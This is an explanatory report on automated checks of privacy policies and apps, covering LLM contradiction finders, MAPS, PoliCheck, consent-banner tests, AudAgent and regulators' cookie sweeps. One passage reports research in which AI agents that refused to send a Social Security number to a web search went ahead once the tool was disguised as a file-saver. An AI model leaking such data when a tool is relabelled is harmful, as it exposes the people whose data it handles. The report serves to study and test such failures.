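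The results also depended on how the researchers delivered the instructions. When they moved the general part of the prompt into a separate system message, GPT-5.2 with the bare prompt found ten real contradictions instead of four. The researchers considered the overall results similar, and the increase may be partly luck because the numbers are so small. A regulator should still expect a different list of contradictions after a minor change to the software.

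### Promises that a policy undermines

In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for a broader problem, in which a policy makes a reassuring promise and then describes a practice that undermines it, even if the two statements don't logically contradict each other. For example, a company may say that it does not sell personal information but that it discloses identifiers to advertising partners. PoliGraph would discard this pair because it treats selling and sharing as different actions. Yet in a 2022 settlement with the retailer Sephora, California's attorney general took the position that giving partners data in return for advertising services can be a sale. A filter based on a sensible linguistic distinction can therefore remove a legally important conflict.

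Brackin's system had three main stages:

1. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, broke each policy into short statements and labelled them as commitments or practices. The system kept a statement if at least two models had extracted it.
2. The system paired each commitment with each practice in the same policy. Filters removed pairs about unrelated matters, and a smaller model estimated whether the remaining statements contradicted each other.
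3. The same three large models judged the surviving pairs, and a majority vote decided.

For the 123 companies in the OPPT collection, the filters reduced 95,585 pairs to 293. The judges confirmed 32 contradictions at 15 of the companies (12.2%). Among the 115 older policies in OPP-115, they confirmed 79 contradictions at 42 companies (36.5%). Brackin used fewer filters on the older collection, so the difference does not show that policies have improved. A later run with the same filters on both collections narrowed the gap from threefold to about twofold.

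The main weakness is validation. Brackin, who has a commercial interest in this technology, reviewed all 111 confirmed contradictions and found none that was clearly wrong, but he already knew the models' verdicts. No independent privacy lawyer checked them, so the system's precision is unknown.

An earlier pilot gives some reason for doubt. A human reviewer judged 45 of 71 flagged pairs to be genuine contradictions, while the panel of models rejected 57. The panel must therefore have rejected at least 31 of the 45 pairs the reviewer considered genuine. Either the panel missed most of the contradictions or the reviewer accepted too many pairs, and Brackin's data are not enough to tell which.

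Some of the contradictions the system counted are also open to question. Nine of the 79 in the older policies came from Kaleida Health, an American hospital group. Its policy promised to obtain written authorisation before sharing health information and then listed exceptions, such as the patient directory. American health-privacy law requires providers to list these exceptions. Brackin counts these pairs of statements as textual contradictions, but many lawyers would read them as a rule and its exceptions.

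In August 2026 Brackin repeated the study with newer extraction models and three Chinese judge models. Under the original selection rule, the rate for the OPPT companies was almost unchanged at 13.0%. It rose to 20.3%, or 25 companies, when Brackin also gave the judge models the pairs that the original rule had excluded. Only nine of the original 15 companies were among the 25. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the list of company names, which a regulator would need.

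### Why vague wording is harder to check

A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but a vague sentence has no second statement to compare it with, and often nothing the company does could make it false. For example, "We may share your information with certain partners" is true whether the company shares data with nobody or with a thousand advertisers.

Vague wording also helps a company pass a contradiction check. Brackin told the judges not to count a practice as a contradiction if a hedged promise allows it. This is logically correct, but a company could respond to a flag by changing "we do not share" to "we generally do not share", which would remove the contradiction and tell readers less.

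The GDPR's requirement for clear and plain language ought to prevent this. The 2018 guidelines that criticised "as long as necessary" also advise companies to avoid words such as "may", "some" and "often", but allow them if a company can show why it could not avoid them. "May" can be accurate if sharing depends on which features a person uses. A reviewer who has only the policy can't tell whether the company had a good reason. Experts who read the same policies in Reidenberg's 2015 study also disagreed about what some statements meant.

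Researchers have tried to measure vagueness. Brackin cites 2016 work by Reidenberg and colleagues that identified four kinds: conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("generally"), possibility ("may") and imprecise quantities ("certain"). The same year, Bhatia and colleagues ranked vague terms by showing people pairs of statements and asking which was vaguer. Lebanoff and Liu (2018) trained software on words and sentences that people had marked as vague.

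These scores are based on human judgements, so they should partly reflect what readers find vague, which makes them useful for comparing two drafts of a policy. But a reader's sense that one sentence is vaguer than another doesn't establish that either breaks the law, and there is no obvious score at which a sentence becomes unlawful.

Another approach is to count broad terms that a policy never explains. Cui and colleagues found the term "profile information" in 178 policies, of which only 17 indicated what it included. For "technical information", 126 of 311 policies did so. Some of the other policies may have contained explanations that PoliGraph missed, since it cannot process tables and has trouble with some lists.

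Language models find more undefined terms, but only about half of GPT-5.2's flags were correct in Aryal's Californian test. The terms the researchers accepted included "transaction history", which the law may not define but most customers would understand. A check for undefined terms can flag wording that is clear and miss defined terms that are very broad.

Brackin also tested whether cautious companies avoid contradictions by promising very little, but found no statistically significant relationship between contradictions and the ratio of practices to commitments across all 123 companies. The median was 1.7 practices per commitment. Airbnb's policy had 10.3 and no confirmed contradictions, while Uber's had 18.2 and three contradictions. The ratio also depends on the models' labels, which nobody had checked against human ones.

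A narrower question would probably be more useful to a regulator than a general vagueness score. For recipients, the checker could test whether a reader can tell from the policy if a particular data broker receives their data. "Certain partners" would fail, while "only the payment companies listed below" would pass. Lawyers would probably agree on this more often than on a rating from one to five, though that would need testing. A lawyer would still have to review each failure, because the GDPR lets companies name categories of recipients instead of individual ones, and "partners" may or may not be specific enough to count as a category.

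## Comparing the policy with what the software does

Careful reading of Snapchat's privacy policy would not have exposed its false statement about location, because the statement was short and clear and the evidence against it was in the app. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the FTC alleged that from June 2011 to February 2013 the policy denied accessing location data, while the Android app sent such data to an analytics company from October 2012 to February 2013. If those dates are complete, the statement was accurate for 16 months and became false when Snapchat changed the app but not the policy.

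The discovery was partly luck, because Richard Hickman, the researcher whose report started the case, was looking at deletion. In 2013 he found that Snapchat hid photos on the recipient's Android phone by changing the file names instead of deleting them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Snapchat's woes escalate with complaint to FTC*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) also complained about deletion, according to its *FTC Finalizes Snapchat Settlement* (2015), but the FTC's case covered location too. The FTC's final order bars Snapchat from misrepresenting how far it protects users' information.

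A regulator that waits for such reports learns only about the apps that somebody happened to examine, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison between an app's privacy policy and what the app does.

### From policy to flag

The 2017 study by Zimmeck and colleagues covered six practices: collecting and sharing device identifiers, location and contact information. Suppose a torch app contains an advertising library, which is ready-made code that a developer adds to an app to show adverts. The library looks up the phone's location, and the app's policy never mentions location. The system would handle the app as follows:

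1. Its text classifiers label the policy. They find nothing about sharing location, so they record the practice as not disclosed.
2. Static analysis lists every place where the app's code calls an Android function that returns protected data, and checks that the app has the permission the function needs. The label on each piece of code shows whether it belongs to the app itself or to one of ten popular advertising and analytics libraries. Here the call comes from a library, so the program records that the app shares location.
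3. The system compares the two results and flags the practice, because the app does it and the policy doesn't disclose it.

| | Policy discloses the practice | Policy does not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| App does it | No flag | Flag |
| App does not do it | No flag | No flag |

The second step is to infer that an app sends data off the phone, without observing that app's traffic. To justify this, the researchers studied the ten libraries by hand. They opened developer accounts, built sample apps and decrypted the traffic to see what each library sent. They then assumed that a library would behave the same way in any app that gave it the necessary permission. This made the analysis fast, at about six seconds per app.

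The comparison favours companies with broad policies. A policy is never flagged for listing more collection or sharing than the app does, so a company could avoid all six flags by writing that it may collect and share everything. The vague wording discussed in the previous section is a problem here too, because the easiest way to make a policy match an app is to make the policy less informative.

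The system can also flag a company that hasn't lied, because it treats silence as a denial. It handles a policy that never mentions location the same way as Snapchat's, which expressly denied collecting it. When the team later examined a million apps, express denials were uncommon, so most flags probably point to omissions rather than false statements. An omission may still break the law, but a regulator would have to make a different case.

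### Testing 240 decisions

The researchers tested the system on 40 apps and their policies. With six practices per app, it had to make 240 decisions. The researchers checked these against the law students' labels for the policies and a manual examination of the apps, including their decrypted traffic.

| | Real inconsistency | No inconsistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged it | 32 | 10 | 42 |
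| System did not flag it | 5 | 193 | 198 |
| Total | 37 | 203 | 240 |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Precision is 32/42, or 76%. About one flag in four was wrong.
- Recall is 32/37, or 86%. The system missed about one real inconsistency in seven.
- Accuracy is (32 + 193)/240, or 94%.

The accuracy is much less impressive than it sounds, because a program that flagged nothing would be 85% accurate (203/240). Judging by its precision and recall, the tool seems reasonably good for choosing which apps to examine but poor for accusing companies automatically.

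The errors also fell very unevenly across the six practices:

| Practice | Correct flags | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting device identifiers | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Collecting location | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Collecting contact information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing device identifiers | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Sharing location | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing contact information | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly half of the flags for collecting location were false. Zimmeck and colleagues blame their list of Android functions, which included too many that apps only occasionally use to collect location. For sharing identifiers, they listed too few functions, which accounts for all five misses. Somebody has to decide both which functions count as evidence of a practice and which words count as disclosing it.

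The perfect results for sharing location and contact information are based on a total of four real cases. Some publishers used one policy for several apps, so the 40 apps had only 23 policies, and misreading one policy could produce several errors.

For the collection of location and device identifiers, the combined analysis was more accurate than the separate accuracies of its two parts would suggest. For location, the policy classifier was right 88% of the time and the app analysis 80%. If both had to be right and their errors were independent, the combined accuracy would be about 70%, but the measured accuracy was 83%. For device identifiers, the predicted accuracy was 74% and the measured accuracy was 95%.

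Many of the system's mistakes don't affect its answer. If an app never uses location, the system can misread everything its policy says about location and still correctly raise no flag. The earlier warning that errors accumulate along a chain of steps therefore overstates the effect on this design's accuracy. The warning still applies to the flags themselves, which depend on the system analyzing both the policy and the app correctly.

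### What the 2017 study found

Of the 17,991 free apps in the study, 8,696 had no link to a privacy policy in the app store. Of those, 12% processed no personal information and so didn't need a policy, and a manual check of 40 others suggested that about one in six had put a policy somewhere else. The remaining 6,198, or 71% of the apps without a link, apparently should have had a policy and didn't.

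Among 9,050 apps with a policy, the system found 16,536 potential inconsistencies, a mean of 1.83 per app. Only 1,461 apps (16%) had none.

Zimmeck and colleagues warn that some of the percentages behind this average may be too high, namely those for collecting device identifiers (50% of apps), collecting location (41%) and sharing device identifiers (63%). Together, these three account for 1.54 of the 1.83. The warning clearly fits the test results for location, where the system raised seven false flags, but fits them poorly for sharing device identifiers, where the system raised one false flag and missed five real cases.

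Correcting roughly for the precision and recall measured in the test lowers the figure for collecting location from 41% to about 22% and that for collecting identifiers from 50% to about 38%, but raises the figure for sharing identifiers from 63% to about 80%. The average falls only to about 1.7. A test on 40 apps is too small to make the corrected figures reliable, but it gives little reason to think that the average is greatly exaggerated. The researchers also describe their figures for sharing as a lower bound, since they looked for only ten libraries.

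They then looked for features that predict an inconsistency. Apps with a badge from Google, such as "Editors' Choice", had substantially lower odds of one, but each extra star in an app's user rating raised the odds by a factor of 1.4. Users evidently don't mark apps down for poor privacy disclosures, which most of them have no way of noticing, so a regulator deciding which apps to check first should probably ignore user ratings.

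### A million apps

MAPS, the successor that Zimmeck and colleagues described in 2019, analysed 1,035,853 free Android apps in April and May 2018, just before the GDPR took effect. It checked for more specific practices than the 2017 system did. Instead of treating location as one category, for example, it checked separately for GPS, mobile-network and Wi-Fi location, and for each it distinguished access by the app's own code from access by third-party code.

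To test MAPS, the team ran 100 apps on a phone that recorded which protected functions they called. The team could not analyse 17 of the apps, in some cases because the app would not run on a modified phone. The mean F1 score for finding potential compliance issues was 71% across the 26 practices with at least one real case.

That mean gives every practice equal weight, however rare it is. Third-party access to device identifiers, with 58 real cases, scored 91%. Third-party access to phone numbers scored 40% on three cases, and the app's own access to phone numbers scored 100% on one. Adding up the cases implied by the published figures gives an overall precision of about 74% and a recall of about 77%. MAPS was therefore about as precise as the 2017 system but missed a larger share of real cases, though its questions were harder.

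MAPS found a mean of 2.89 potential issues per app. It checked for more than four times as many practices as the earlier study, so this result is not evidence that apps had since become worse.

The location figures are easier to interpret. MAPS found that 15.3% of apps accessed location in some way and that 12.1% had at least one potential issue related to it, so about four out of five apps that accessed location potentially failed to disclose some part of that access properly. These percentages exclude the 160,695 apps whose links led to no policy that MAPS could read. Of the remaining 875,000 or so apps, 12.1% is about 106,000.

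More than half of those 875,000 apps had no link to a policy, and for them any access to location counted as an issue. The 12.1% therefore combines apps that published no policy with apps whose policy left something out. A regulator can find missing policies without analyzing code or language, so finding part of the 12.1% required little of MAPS's analysis.

Recently updated apps were more likely than older apps to have a privacy policy, and their policies described more practices. Yet they also had more potential issues, because they did more with users' data. The number of issues per practice was falling, so developers seem to have been getting better at disclosure, but not fast enough to keep up with the growing amount they had to disclose. Counting how many companies publish a policy would have shown steady progress but not the increase in potential issues.

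Third-party code caused more potential issues than the developers' own code for every type of data. Developers may not know what a library does, although the ten most common advertising and analytics services all told them in their documentation to get users' consent. Some problems also came from very few sources. For example, 644 books and reference apps had a policy and accessed mobile-network location through their own code. Of these, 146 appeared to come from one developer that made custom conference apps and reused the same policy, so one letter to that developer might have fixed nearly a quarter of the group.

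### Which company receives the data

The 2017 system and MAPS recognised only two kinds of recipient, the app's own company and everybody else. Suppose a policy says "We share your location with our mapping provider" but the app sends location to an advertising network. Both count as sharing with a third party, so neither system would flag the discrepancy. Officials in California who tried the 2017 system wanted to know which third party received which data.

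PoliCheck, which Andow and colleagues released in 2020, addresses this problem with the same kind of hierarchy of recipients as PolicyLint. It starts from network traffic, where the destination address can reveal which company received the data. It then checks whether the policy covers that type of data and that company.

The table shows how this would work for an app that sends email addresses to an invented advertising network called AdCo.

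| What the policy says | Result |
|---|---|
| "We share your email address with AdCo." | Clear disclosure |
| "We share personal information with third parties." | Vague disclosure |
| "We collect your email address." | Omitted, because the policy mentions only the company itself |
| "We do not share your email address with third parties." | Incorrect |
| Both of the last two statements about sharing: one affirming it, one denying it | Ambiguous |

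This makes the results much more useful to anyone who has to act on them. A false statement like Snapchat's no longer gets the same flag as an omission, and a policy no longer passes without comment because it uses the broadest terms. The approach still depends on knowing who owns each internet address and on reading the policy correctly. It also identifies only the first company to receive the data. If AdCo passes the email address to a data broker, the app's traffic won't show it.

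### Checking apps against the user's choice

Reading the policy is a large source of error in all of these systems. One way to avoid this error is to compare the app's behaviour with something simpler than prose. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (Morel, Santos and colleagues, 2026) does this with consent banners, which ask European users whether they accept tracking.

Many banners follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, an advertising-industry standard that records each user's choices as a short code on the phone. Other companies' software is supposed to obey these choices and can read them directly because the framework, like P3P, uses fixed terms.

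The researchers downloaded 4,482 popular Android apps and found that 576 used the framework. They used a program to accept or refuse everything in the banners, then decrypted the apps' traffic and searched it for the phone's advertising ID, a unique code that lets advertisers recognise a device across apps. They measured the traffic for 20 seconds after a choice, and separately for 40 seconds after starting the app with the choice already saved.

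| Choice in the banner | Sent the advertising ID just after the choice (513 apps) | Sent it with the choice already saved (550 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 217 (42.3%) | 367 (66.7%) |
| Refuse everything | 145 (28.2%) | 364 (66.2%) |

Refusing made some difference in the first few seconds but practically none once the choice was saved, when the totals differed by three apps out of 550. Many apps seem to send the ID as they start, whatever the user has decided. Of 513 apps, 284 (55.3%) sent it before the user had made any choice.

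This is stronger evidence than a flag from static analysis, because the researchers saw the data leave the device. It needs no assumption about what silence means. The remaining legal question is whether the company needed consent. Morel and colleagues argue that it did, since the advertising ID exists for advertising, and both the French data protection authority and Google's own advertising service say that consent is required. A company might reply that it used the ID for something else, and traffic alone would not disprove this, because it shows what an app sent and where, but not what the recipient did with it.

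The study probably missed some sharing. The researchers searched for data in plain form and would not have recognised an ID that an app had scrambled before sending. They left the apps idle instead of using them. They also couldn't download 585 of the apps they had selected, most often because the store detected that their phone was simulated on a computer. Software that can recognise a test device could in principle share less data on one, although the study reports no sign of this.

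Most developers were consistent across their apps. When the choice was saved, 238 developers had only apps that sent the ID without consent, 131 had only apps that didn't, and 12 had some of each. This suggests the cause is how a developer sets up its apps, so a regulator could correct all of them with one investigation. Google supplied about 90% of the banners, so changing its default settings might achieve more than hundreds of separate cases.

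The study tested whether apps respected the user's choice and did not examine their privacy policies. An app could ignore every refusal and still have a policy that accurately describes its tracking. The 66.2% is therefore not an update of the 2017 or MAPS figures.

### Policies for AI agents

A phone app contains a fixed set of instructions, so a researcher can inspect them in advance. An AI agent, in which a language model decides which tools to use to complete a task, may send different data every time it runs. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, therefore check the agent while it works. Their program, AudAgent, runs on the user's computer and proceeds roughly like this:

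1. Four language models each turn the privacy policy into a list. For every type of data, the list records how the company collects it, why, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent retains the types that at least three models identified.
2. As the agent works, AudAgent reads the messages that pass between the user, the model and outside tools such as a search engine. A separate program, Microsoft's Presidio, picks out personal data.
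3. AudAgent follows each item through the permitted stages. An email address might be allowed to go from the user to the agent, and then to one named service within 30 days. Anything else is a potential violation.
4. It displays the violation to the user or, in a stricter mode, blocks the message.

In the main demonstration, a user asked an agent to find more contact details for a friend called Bob. The agent put Bob's email address into a web search, and AudAgent flagged it for breaking a rule against sending personal email addresses to outside tools. The researchers had added that rule themselves. The policy of Anthropic, whose model ran the agent, allowed the agent to collect and process Bob's data. The demonstration shows that AudAgent can enforce a precise rule, but does not show it catching a company in breach of its policy.

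A second experiment used American Social Security numbers. Agents built on four companies' models all refused to put such a number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, only the agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o still refused. The DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation first, and the agents based on Claude and Gemini went ahead. Here too the policies were the weak part. None of them explicitly protected these numbers, and a check against a policy can be no stricter than the policy itself, so AudAgent needed a built-in rule to stop the agents.

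Detecting personal data was also difficult. On 100 prompts from one collection, AudAgent had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.75, for an F1 of 0.80. On 100 samples from a harder collection, recall fell to 0.52 and F1 to 0.57. AudAgent missed a quarter of the personal data in the first test and almost half in the second, and it cannot check the handling of data it doesn't detect.

Its version of a policy is also very simple. It reduces every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the task, which discards most of what a policy says about purposes. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and found some statements too vague to convert at all. For example, OpenAI's policy listed factors the company considers when deciding how long to keep data, but no program could derive a deadline from them.

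### What a test from outside can miss

MAPS looks for code that obtains data, but it doesn't follow the data afterwards. If a torch app read the phone's location to work out when the sun sets and never sent it anywhere, MAPS would still record that the app accessed location. Some of the code it finds may never run. The difference between accessing data and transmitting it matters legally because, according to the MAPS team, establishing a violation of the American law on children's privacy requires evidence that the data left the device.

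Monitoring an app's traffic avoids this problem, but a test records only what happens while it is running. A 40-second test will probably miss an app that uploads a user's contacts once a week. Zimmeck and colleagues suggest using static analysis to pick out suspicious apps and then running only those. This seems sensible because it takes less work than running every app and gives a regulator much better evidence before contacting a company. However, it won't catch cases that static analysis missed.

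Developers can also make code hard to analyse by obfuscating it, which replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones. Many do this, often just to stop competitors copying their code. In the 2017 study, obfuscation completely prevented analysis of only 64 of 18,055 apps (0.4%). That figure excludes any apps where the analysis finished but missed something. MAPS attributes code with a scrambled label to the app's own developer. This caused no errors in the team's check, but it would be an obvious way to hide a third-party library. Some publishers also add their own layer of encryption, so even decrypted traffic is unreadable.

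These tools were designed to check apps from ordinary developers, most of whom are probably careless rather than devious, and their error rates were measured on the same kind of apps. A company that wanted to deceive a regulator and knew how the checker worked could evade detection much more often than the average app in the test sets.

The most serious limit is that nobody outside the company can see what happens to data on its servers, including whether the company sells them, combines them with other records, uses them for a new purpose or deletes them on time. Many of a privacy policy's most important promises are about these things. A better program for analysing apps would not help, although the company can check its own servers and a regulator with legal powers can demand records.

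Hickman could test Snapchat's promise to delete photos because the files were still on a phone he could examine. If Snapchat had removed them from the phone and kept copies on its servers, he would have found nothing wrong.

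## What regulators have done with automated checks

The California attorney general's office and the FTC have each tried one of the app checkers that Zimmeck and colleagues built. No public record links either tool to an enforcement case or shows that either office kept using it. Regulators have had much more success with simpler website tests, which check whether a site tracks visitors without their consent and don't examine its privacy policy.

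### The California pilot

In October 2016 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, launched an online form for reporting apps and websites that appeared to break CalOPPA. Grounds for a report included failing to notify users of significant changes to a privacy policy, according to the law firm Vorys. The form relied on people to notice problems, but Harris's office was also working with Carnegie Mellon University on software that would look for violations automatically, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Officials had by then been piloting the software for several months, according to the news page of the Usable Privacy Policy Project, the research project behind both tools.

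Zimmeck and colleagues turned their 2017 system into a web application for the office's lawyers. A lawyer could enter one app or a batch and see the flags for each app.

The lawyers wanted more detail than the first version gave them. It might report that an app shared contact information and device identifiers without naming the recipient, such as the advertising network InMobi. The lawyers needed to know who received which data because some kinds of sharing make a stronger case than others. Under CalOPPA, an email address is personally identifiable information by itself, but a device identifier counts only in combination with other details.

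The app analysis couldn't detect contact details that people typed in, as they often do, so the researchers made the new version look for Facebook's login feature, which gives an app the user's name and Facebook ID. The new version also searched the app for links to a privacy policy, because the attorney general's guidance told publishers to put a link there as well as in the app store. If the links led to different policies, the program checked the app against each one.

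To test the new version, the researchers picked 20 popular apps at random and asked the lawyers how they interpreted each app's policy. The lawyers' readings served as the answer key. The published scores imply these counts:

| Practice | Correct flags | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting device identifiers | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Collecting location | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Collecting contact information | 3 | 0 | 1 |
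| Sharing device identifiers | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Sharing location | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Sharing contact information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 11 | 1 |

Overall precision was therefore 73% and recall 97%. Precision was about the same as in the researchers' own test on 40 apps, and recall was better. The result is also more relevant to enforcement, because the people who interpreted the policies would also have had to argue the case. But half of the correct flags were for sharing device identifiers, which the lawyers considered weaker grounds, and none were for sharing contact information.

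The lawyers told the researchers that the system could significantly increase their productivity. They had limited resources, and it could show them which categories of app to concentrate on and which apps needed less of their time. They also found it useful for estimating how well apps in general complied with CalOPPA, and it alerted them to some vaguely worded policies. This feedback is encouraging, but it was reported by the tool's builders, who didn't measure how much time the tool saved.

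Because the attorney general's office might use the pilot system for enforcement, Zimmeck and colleagues did not tell any app publishers about the problems they had found. The publishers therefore had no chance to correct their policies in response. A few companies had made such corrections after hearing from the PolicyLint team.

### The FTC trial

The FTC surveyed children's apps by hand three times between 2012 and 2015, and called the results disappointing. Its staff later tried using MAPS, the larger system from 2019, to look for breaches of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

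MAPS had an interface that let officials filter apps by store category, by the data an app accessed and by the third-party code it contained. Zimmeck and colleagues and the FTC staff used it to select nine popular apps from Google's Designed for Families programme, whose developers had all assured Google that they complied with COPPA. MAPS reported 60 practices across the nine apps, and the researchers checked each one by hand:

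| Result of the manual check | Practices |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 47 |
| False | 10 |
| Unknown | 3 |

The researchers calculated a precision of 82%, excluding the three unknown cases. Including them would put it between 78% and 83%. The researchers found no practices that MAPS had missed. Legal experts separately read the nine policies and agreed with the system's analysis of them. One policy was a single line stating that the app did not collect or disclose any personal information, but third-party code in the app accessed cookies, device identifiers and the identity of the user's mobile network.

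Even that app may not have broken the law. "Confirmed" meant only that the app's code accessed the data, and a COPPA case needs evidence that the data left the device. To get that evidence, someone would have had to run the nine apps and record their traffic. Zimmeck and colleagues don't report whether the FTC did this.

The same paper describes a pilot with a large European maker of electronic devices, which used MAPS to check some of its own apps against the GDPR. One app had come with an acquisition, and the company could no longer reach the people who wrote it. The compliance team checked every flag by hand, and the researchers had the impression that the tool sped up the review. A company can act on a flag much more easily than a regulator can, because it can correct the policy or remove the code without proving anything to a court.

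### What became of the two tools

The Usable Privacy Policy Project planned to transfer its technology to industry and regulators in a transition phase. In October 2019, a project poster still listed the work with California and the FTC as pilots (Usable Privacy Policy Project, 2019). The project's news page mentions conference talks, newspaper articles and awards up to March 2021, but no enforcement case that began with either tool. It also reports that California adopted an icon the researchers had designed for opting out of the sale of personal data.

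A research group would normally want to publicize a successful case, so the silence suggests that there wasn't one. It doesn't prove this, because enforcement offices rarely explain how they first came across a company, and an official could have used a flag as a private tip.

### Cookie checks in the United Kingdom

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection authority, ran a much larger programme that left privacy policies aside. It tested the country's 1,000 most visited websites on three points:

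- whether the site stored non-essential advertising cookies on a visitor's device before the visitor could accept or reject them
- whether rejecting these cookies was as easy as accepting them
- whether the site stored them even though the visitor had not consented

The ICO (2025) announced the results in December 2025:

| Outcome | Websites |
|---|---|
| Passed without any intervention | 415 |
| Failed at first, then passed after contact from the ICO | 564 |
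| Still failing | 21 |

Of the 585 sites that failed at first, 96% later passed. The ICO began with letters, opened investigations where the letters didn't work, and issued 17 preliminary enforcement notices, which warn an organisation that formal action may follow. At least 547 sites passed without receiving a notice.

One reason is that the ICO approached the whole market at once. According to its *Online tracking strategy*, companies often said they wanted to change but would lose revenue to competitors if they acted alone. The ICO also worked with the companies that supply cookie banners to nearly 80% of the top 500 sites, and these suppliers changed their default settings.

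How much regulators have automated is harder to establish. In January 2024 the ICO (2024) announced that it was developing "an AI solution" to find non-compliant cookie banners and would hold a hackathon. It had already reviewed the top 100 sites and written to 53 of them. But in March 2024 it said in reply to a freedom-of-information request (ICO's *IC-294679-P8T7*, 2024) that it had used no scanning tool or software to identify cookies in that review, which presumably means staff checked the sites manually.

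By January 2025 the ICO (2025) had assessed the top 200 sites and raised concerns with 134 of them. In its strategy for that year, it promised automated monitoring. The ICO's *Online tracking strategy update* (2025) reports that by July it had written to all 1,000 sites and was assessing their responses, so at least some of the work at that stage seems to have involved reading companies' replies.

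The clearest evidence of automation comes from a contract notice, the ICO's *Online Scanning Services* (2025). The ICO agreed to pay Boltive, an American company, £99,680 for regular scans that find cookies and check whether a site meets the legal requirements. It signed the contract on 14 November 2025, less than three weeks before it announced the results. The programme had been running for most of the year by then, so most of the testing can't have been done under this contract.

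The ICO therefore checked the first 100 sites manually, and its continuing monitoring is largely automated. What happened in between is unclear. The ICO disclosed some information about its AI tool in response to a request in June 2025 (ICO, *IC-387884-W6C3*, 2025), but neither the July update nor the December announcement mentions the tool.

Outsiders can't easily check the results either. In April 2025 the ICO refused to name the 1,000 sites or explain how it had chosen them, saying this could undermine its work (ICO's *IC-371985-L8D1*, 2025). It withheld the dataset again in March 2026 (ICO's *IC-479478-B9S0*, 2026), three months after announcing the results. Its announcements give no error rates. Researchers could test a similar list themselves. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) have built a public service for studying consent banners automatically and used their methods on the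 top 10,000 websites across 31 countries. But without the ICO's list and test dates, researchers couldn't tell whether a different result was due to a mistake by the ICO or a later change to the site.

The 979 passes reflect each site's most recent test, and sites do change. The ICO acknowledged the risk that some would return to their old practices once they thought nobody was looking.

The three tests also cover only part of what the ICO considers wrong with online tracking. Its strategy describes four problems: people get no real choice, they have to choose without clear information, companies use data in ways that conflict with their promises, and people can't later change their minds. The tests mainly address the first. A site could pass all three and still break its promises about how it uses the data of people who click "accept".

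### Cookie checks in the Netherlands and Saxony

The Dutch data protection authority has a similar programme with a fixed budget. *Dutch DPA intensifies cookie enforcement*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the authority monitors around 10,000 websites a year and intends to warn 500 organisations a year. *Dutch Data Protection Authority targets misleading cookie banners*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes 500 warnings a year until the total reaches 10,000. That would take 20 years, so Hogan Lovells' version is more plausible. The authority began with 50 warnings. An organisation that doesn't fix its banner within three months risks a formal investigation and a fine.

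The Dutch government set aside €500,000 a year for the extra supervision from 2024 to 2026, according to its letter to parliament. If all of it went on warnings, each would cost €1,000. If Dutch sites failed as often as the big British ones did at first, nearly 6,000 of the 10,000 monitored sites would have a problem, and the authority would warn fewer than one in ten of them each year. The authority can also impose large fines. Bruggeman (2025), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority continues its hunt for bad cookie banners*, reports that the drugstore chain Kruidvat was fined €600,000 over tracking cookies and a banner that did not comply with the rules. The fine was announced in the summer of 2024.

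Saxony's data protection commissioner, the SDTB, scanned more sites than either of them but asked a narrower question. In May 2024 it examined about 30,000 Saxon websites to get an overview of their privacy, concentrating on third-party connections and tracking cookies. The most common problem was Google Analytics, a service that records how visitors use a site. The SDTB (2024) found that 2,300 sites, or nearly 8%, used it unlawfully because they collected data without first getting the visitor's consent.

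The SDTB wrote to the operators in June, asking them to fix this and to check their sites for other content that needed consent. By October more than 1,500 sites had improved. The SDTB also published before-and-after figures for the sites it had contacted:

| | June 2024 | October 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites connecting to third parties | 2,304 | 1,964 | 15% |
| Sites setting cookies | 2,165 | 1,579 | 27% |
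| Sites setting third-party cookies | 1,716 | 944 | 45% |
| Total number of cookies | 14,683 | 7,815 | 47% |

This is a good result for one round of letters. However, only 340 sites had stopped connecting to third parties altogether by October, so at least 1,160 of the sites that had improved were still doing so. Many operators seem to have fixed the problem the letter named but done less about the general request to check everything else.

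When the SDTB handles a complaint, it follows a technical test with a legal assessment rather than leaving the legal decision to the scanner, according to its January 2026 slides, *Cookies und Drittanbieter in Websites und Apps datenschutzkonform einbinden*. It then hears the operator, warns of possible sanctions and tries to reach a solution. It can issue orders, but coercive fines are the exception. The SDTB was also building a laboratory with tools for more complicated checks of websites and apps.

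American states have started to test websites in a similar way. In 2025 several attorneys general wrote to businesses that appeared to ignore opt-out signals, according to Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control in the Spotlight* (2025). Global Privacy Control is a signal a browser sends to tell a site not to sell or share the user's data. Like P3P, it is a fixed code that software can read, but several states now require companies to obey it. An official can turn the signal on, visit a site and see what the site sends to advertisers.

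These tests can reveal problems at companies whose documents and banners look fine. According to AdExchanger's *Regulators Want Privacy In Practice*, the health website Healthline had a consent banner that didn't work because the company had misconfigured it. The site kept sharing data about people who had opted out, and Healthline paid California $1.55 million to settle the case.

### Regulators that check the text itself

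Poland's consumer authority, UOKiK, is one of the few regulators that use software to interpret legal documents. Its tool, ARBUZ, searches standard consumer contracts for terms that may be unfair, and officials decide what to do about them. UOKiK could draw on a public register of thousands of clauses that a Polish court had declared unlawful. Court rulings are far better evidence of what the law means than a majority vote among law students, and no privacy regulator has an equivalent collection of labelled examples.

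Unfair terms are also easier to check for than missing information or false statements in a privacy policy. Because the software looks for wording that is present, an official can read the flagged clause and judge it. The wording itself can break the law, so UOKiK doesn't have to find out what the company does on its servers.

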